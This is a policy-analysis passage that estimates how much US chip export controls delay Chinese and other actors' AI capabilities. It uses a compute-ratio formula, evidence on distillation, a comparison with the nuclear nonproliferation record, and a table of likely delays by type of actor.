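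Estimates of algorithmic progress vary much more. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates, in which the compute needed for a given result halves every six to eight months, roughly a three- to fourfold improvement a year. One of them, *The Price of Progress* (2025), measures the cost of running models rather than training them, so the three agree less closely than they appear to. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds an improvement of only about 1.6-fold a year when the training data and model size stay fixed.

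*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is at the other extreme. It tracks the least training compute used so far to reach each level of ability, and finds that the compute needed to match a level falls about 60-fold a year. This is closer to a follower's experience, since a follower is trying to match a level that somebody has already reached. But the figure depends on subjective weights for the levels and on scores from public tests, which developers can tune their models to pass.

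The slow case in the table multiplies the lowest figures, 2.5 for compute and 1.6 for algorithms, to give a g of 4. The middle case uses 10, the recent growth rate of effective training compute in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* OpenAI's and Anthropic's spending implies about the same rate if algorithms improve threefold a year. The fast case multiplies fourfold compute growth by MIRI's figure of 60. The rows show how far the controls may have widened the American advantage. Based on the evidence on chips, they widened it by a factor of 1.1 to 3, most likely about 2. The cells give the delay in months.

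| Controls widened the advantage by | Slow (g = 4) | Middle (g = 10) | Fast (g = 240) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 2 times | 6.0 | 3.6 | 1.5 |
| 3 times | 9.5 | 5.7 | 2.4 |

The middle estimate is therefore 3.6 months. It would be close to zero if SemiAnalysis is right about the scale of smuggling.

The formula also gives a total lag, which researchers can measure. In the middle case, with the present ratio of five to seven, China is eight to ten months behind. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. Recently, the best open-weight models have trailed by about four months, although the gap to unreleased American models is longer.

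The middle case gives a longer lag than recent measurements show, perhaps because Chinese developers save compute by copying, or because catching up is much easier than the middle growth rate implies. The fast case gives a lag of three and a half to four and a quarter months, which fits the recent measurements, and it cuts the delay to about a month and a half. The lag alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

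### What copying does to the estimate

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines how a laboratory with a tenth of the leaders' compute might keep up. Such a laboratory could invent better algorithms, but the leaders can run more experiments and pay more for researchers. It could also reproduce the leaders' methods. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release, and several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first. But the leaders can also copy the smaller laboratory's methods, especially if its models are open.

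Distillation helps the follower most. The newsletter's evidence, which is patchy by its own account, suggests that distillation can cut the compute needed several-fold. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of their training tokens (the fragments of text a model learns from), using a process that included distillation. But smaller models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 performed worse than the original, which scored 71.5 per cent on a hard science test. The version with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1 per cent, and the one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8. According to the newsletter, distillation probably narrows a tenfold gap several-fold without closing it.

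Copying shortens the lag but not necessarily the delay. If copying lets a Chinese laboratory manage with a third of the compute, the effective compute ratio falls from six to two with controls and from three to one without them. In the middle case, the lag falls by 5.7 months either way, so the delay is still 3.6 months.

This no longer holds if copying would have let the follower catch up fully without controls, because copying can't take it past the leader. If distillation saved a factor of four, the laboratory under controls would be 2.1 months behind and the one without controls would be level with the leader, so the delay would fall to 2.1 months. Copying also takes time. According to the newsletter, a follower that understood a new model on the day of its release would still need a training run of perhaps three months. If a Chinese laboratory would have been three months behind for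 that reason alone, controls explain only one month of a four-month lag.

By the same arithmetic, a follower that lost a threefold saving from distillation would fall another 5.7 months behind, which is probably more than the chip controls have achieved. That is an upper limit, because account checks cannot stop all copying while the best models are on sale to the public.

The formula also assumes that the follower has the leader's algorithms. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) supports this assumption. It found that many important innovations needed little computing power, so hardware controls are unlikely to slow a rival's algorithmic progress. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that about half of the innovations in two leading open models took the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s to develop.

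### What could lengthen it

Scher also notes that several of the most valuable innovations help more at large scale, and that ideas which work in small experiments often fail in big ones. In the extreme case, a capability would require a fixed amount of compute however good the algorithms were, and a follower would have to wait for its supply of chips to grow. With compute growing between 2.5-fold and fourfold a year, doubling the American advantage would then add six to nine months of delay. By the same calculation, a sixfold advantage would put China 15 to 24 months behind. No recent measurement shows a lag that long, so minimum compute requirements have not yet held Chinese developers back much.

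A widening compute gap is a more likely reason for a longer delay. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post that draws on the Institute for Progress, expects the United States to add 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026 without smuggling, and 10 times as much with it. New chips soon dominate the total, because if the stock grows 2.5-fold a year, three-fifths of it is less than a year old. If the overall ratio rises to 10, when it would have been three without controls, the middle case gives a delay of 6.3 months. A ratio of 20 gives 9.9 months. Chinese companies would have to lose most of their smuggled and rented chips for the ratio to rise that far.

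The ratio without controls is also uncertain. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) argues that, without controls, SMIC would have received its first EUV machine in 2019 and probably bought many more. It might then have become the second-largest maker of advanced AI chips. If so, the limits on machines could matter more over time than the limits on chips. If China's own chip production had brought the ratio down to 1.5, today's ratio of six would represent a delay of 7.2 months. This scenario is a guess, and it would apply more to the late 2020s than to today.

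The formula also leaves out how research depends on compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses a model in which better algorithms come from experiments that need chips. In such a model, a follower with fewer chips that could not copy would also improve its algorithms more slowly, so its lag would grow every year instead of staying constant. Restrictions on copying and on chips would then reinforce each other.

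Finally, the formula covers only the best model a country can train. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that controls affect a country's whole AI industry more than any one training run. A government or company that concentrates scarce chips on a single model has fewer left for experiments and customers. DeepSeek had to restrict access to its service after releasing R1, presumably for lack of chips, according to AI Frontiers. The same article cites reports that up to 80 per cent of China's AI chips may be idle, many of them in badly run state data centres. Idle chips also make the compute ratio less certain. ChinaTalk's demand-based estimate is about 558,000 H100-equivalents, and it reaches 2.8 million only by assuming that China uses a fifth of its chips' capacity.

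### Comparison with the nuclear record

The average successful bomb project took about seven years if it began before 1970 and about seventeen if it began later. There are two ways to apply that slowdown to AI, and they give very different estimates of the delay.

The first estimate uses the ratio of the nuclear timelines, seventeen years to seven, or about 2.4. If controls had stretched China's AI lag in the same proportion, a measured lag of four months would have been 1.7 months without them, a delay of 2.3 months. A measured lag of seven months would include a delay of about four. But much of the nuclear slowdown had other causes. Supplier controls alone probably lengthened nuclear projects by 10 to 50 per cent, which would imply an AI delay of about ten days to a little over two months for the same lags.

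The second method, absolute scaling, applies the nuclear delay in years directly to AI. Nuclear controls and everything that came with them added ten years, and supplier controls alone added perhaps one to five. If China were even two years behind, its best models in December 2026 would be no better than American ones from late 2024. Public releases show that they are far better, which rules out absolute scaling.

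The proportional scaling is more defensible, since a barrier that slows each step should add less time to a short project than to a long one, but it is still weak evidence. The gap between the two nuclear averages is fragile, and much of it may reflect bad management, which DeepSeek and Moonshot do not seem to suffer from. A bomb is also a fixed target that a state reaches once, whereas an AI developer is trying to catch up with a leader that keeps advancing and makes the work cheaper for those behind. The proportional result is close to the formula's, but the two methods have so little in common that the agreement may be chance.

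### The range for each actor

The table combines the formula with the measured lags. Each delay is the time lost compared with a world in which the actor could buy chips and use the best models freely.

| Actor | Best source of AI | Likely delay | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determined rival with its own laboratories | Its own models | 1 to 6 months, most likely 2 to 4 | A compute ratio of 10 to 20 could raise it to 6 to 10 months |
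| Ally offered access | American models on sale | None in normal times; 2 to 9 weeks when a developer limits a new model to selected partners | About 3 months if Washington cuts off access |
| State without laboratories or access | Published weights | 2 to 6 months | About 3 years if nobody publishes |
| Criminal or terrorist group | Published weights on rented chips | 4 to 7 months for hacking; up to a year on a home computer | Much longer if nobody publishes |

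For the determined rival, the lower end of the estimate allows for fast catch-up and for the months that copying would take anyway. The upper end comes from combining the middle growth rate with the largest plausible effect on compute. The delay could be zero if smuggling is as large as SemiAnalysis thinks. It could be nine or ten months only if effective compute grows slowly and the controls both tripled the American advantage and caused almost all of China's lag on the hardest tests.

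An ally's delay depends more on political decisions than on technology. An ally loses no time while it can buy the models, and the June 2026 order delayed it by 18 days. If Washington cut off access for longer, the ally could fall back on the best open-weight model, which was 93 days behind on 3 December. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that withdrawing the Biden administration's rule on chips and weights left the underlying export laws intact, so a later administration could write a similar rule.

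The last two actors depend on what other people publish, so their lag can change suddenly. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights appeared in July. If no other open model had improved on it, the lag would have reached 195 days by early November. Then Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the lag for everyone who could run it fell to 64 days. This happened without any government lifting a restriction or any work by the countries and gangs that benefited.

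Without such releases, a small state would have to train its own model. A country with 500 advanced chips would have a thousandth as many as a leader with 500,000, which gives a lag of three years in the middle case, even if the country knows the leader's methods. Woodward and Rogoyski's estimate that a few million dollars can now reproduce a model from three years ago suggests a similar lag. A single Chinese company that publishes its models therefore shortens the delay for such a state by more than two years, far more than the delay that chip controls impose on China.

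The contrast with nuclear weapons is sharpest for terrorists, because they can download an AI model but not enriched uranium. Hymans argues that since many states still struggle to build a bomb, claims that a stateless group could easily make one deserve scepticism. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* describes tests by SaferAI, a non-profit, in which GLM-5.2 was a few months behind leading closed models on hacking and biology tasks and refused none of the dangerous ones. The table's estimate of four to seven months comes from hacking tests, and nobody has measured the delay for biological weapons nearly as well. A group that wanted to make a pathogen would also need materials and laboratory skill, which open weights do not supply.

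### Published estimates

Most published figures measure the American lead, so they include the months that China would have trailed without restrictions. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* puts China three to six months behind through 2028 because China lacks compute, even though it steals algorithms and finished models. This is a scenario forecast, but it agrees with the lag that researchers measured in 2026.

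Astral Codex Ten equates a tenfold advantage in compute with a lead of one to two years. Under the formula, a one-year lead implies that effective compute grows tenfold a year, and a two-year lead implies about threefold growth. All the combined growth rates above are faster than that threefold rate, so one year is easier to defend than two.

The largest claim comes from *2028* (2026), a policy paper by Anthropic, which sells models that compete with Chinese ones. The paper argues that tighter chip controls and curbs on distillation together might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months, and cites a study in which stronger controls leave America with about 11 times China's compute. With that ratio and no copying, the middle case gives a lag of 12.5 months. About seven of these months would come from widening the ratio from three to 11, and the rest from ending a threefold saving through distillation.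 The lower end of Anthropic's range is therefore achievable in theory if both policies succeed completely, but neither has yet come close. A lead of 24 months would require a ratio of 100.

Other researchers expect much less delay. AI Frontiers concluded in July 2025 that chip controls had not seriously slowed the improvement of Chinese models, because their scores were close to those of American models. A small lag shows that the delay is small but not that it is zero, since with more chips China might have caught up. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) finds little evidence that controls create a lasting performance gap, and notes that they have rarely stopped a technology from spreading in the long run. But it cites a forecast that Huawei's output will keep shrinking relative to Nvidia's until 2027, which suggests the gap in output will last at least a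 few years. RAND thinks the controls have substantially slowed China but does not estimate by how many months.

According to Epoch AI's newsletter, the gap between Chinese and American models probably won't narrow much for two or three years, and what happens after that is uncertain. It says leading companies might use their own models to speed up research, which would widen the gap even if the compute ratio stayed the same.

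### When AI improves faster

Faster progress shortens the delay in months, because ln g is in the denominator of the formula. If automated research raised the growth of effective compute from tenfold to a hundredfold a year, doubling the American advantage would cause a delay of 1.8 months instead of 3.6. Conversely, *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* estimates that if compute grew half as fast, the length of task that AI can complete would also grow half as fast. The delay from a fixed compute ratio would then be about twice as long.

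A rival with half the compute it would have had is behind by a factor of two in effective compute, whether it takes six months or six weeks to catch up. But each month of delay now represents a larger gap in ability. Epoch AI's index of the best models rose by six points a year before September 2024 and by 14 points a year after it, so a delay of 3.6 months equaled about two points at the old rate and equals about four at the new one. Epoch AI also found that open-weight models have been eight points behind on average since January 2026, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

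Two governments competing for military or economic advantage may care mostly about the difference in ability between their AI systems, so a short delay can still be valuable to the leader when AI is improving quickly. Defenders need calendar time, because a volunteer who maintains open-source software, or a hospital that has to replace old equipment, works at much the same speed however quickly AI improves. If a restriction that used to give them four months gives them two, they can make roughly half as many repairs before attackers have the new model.
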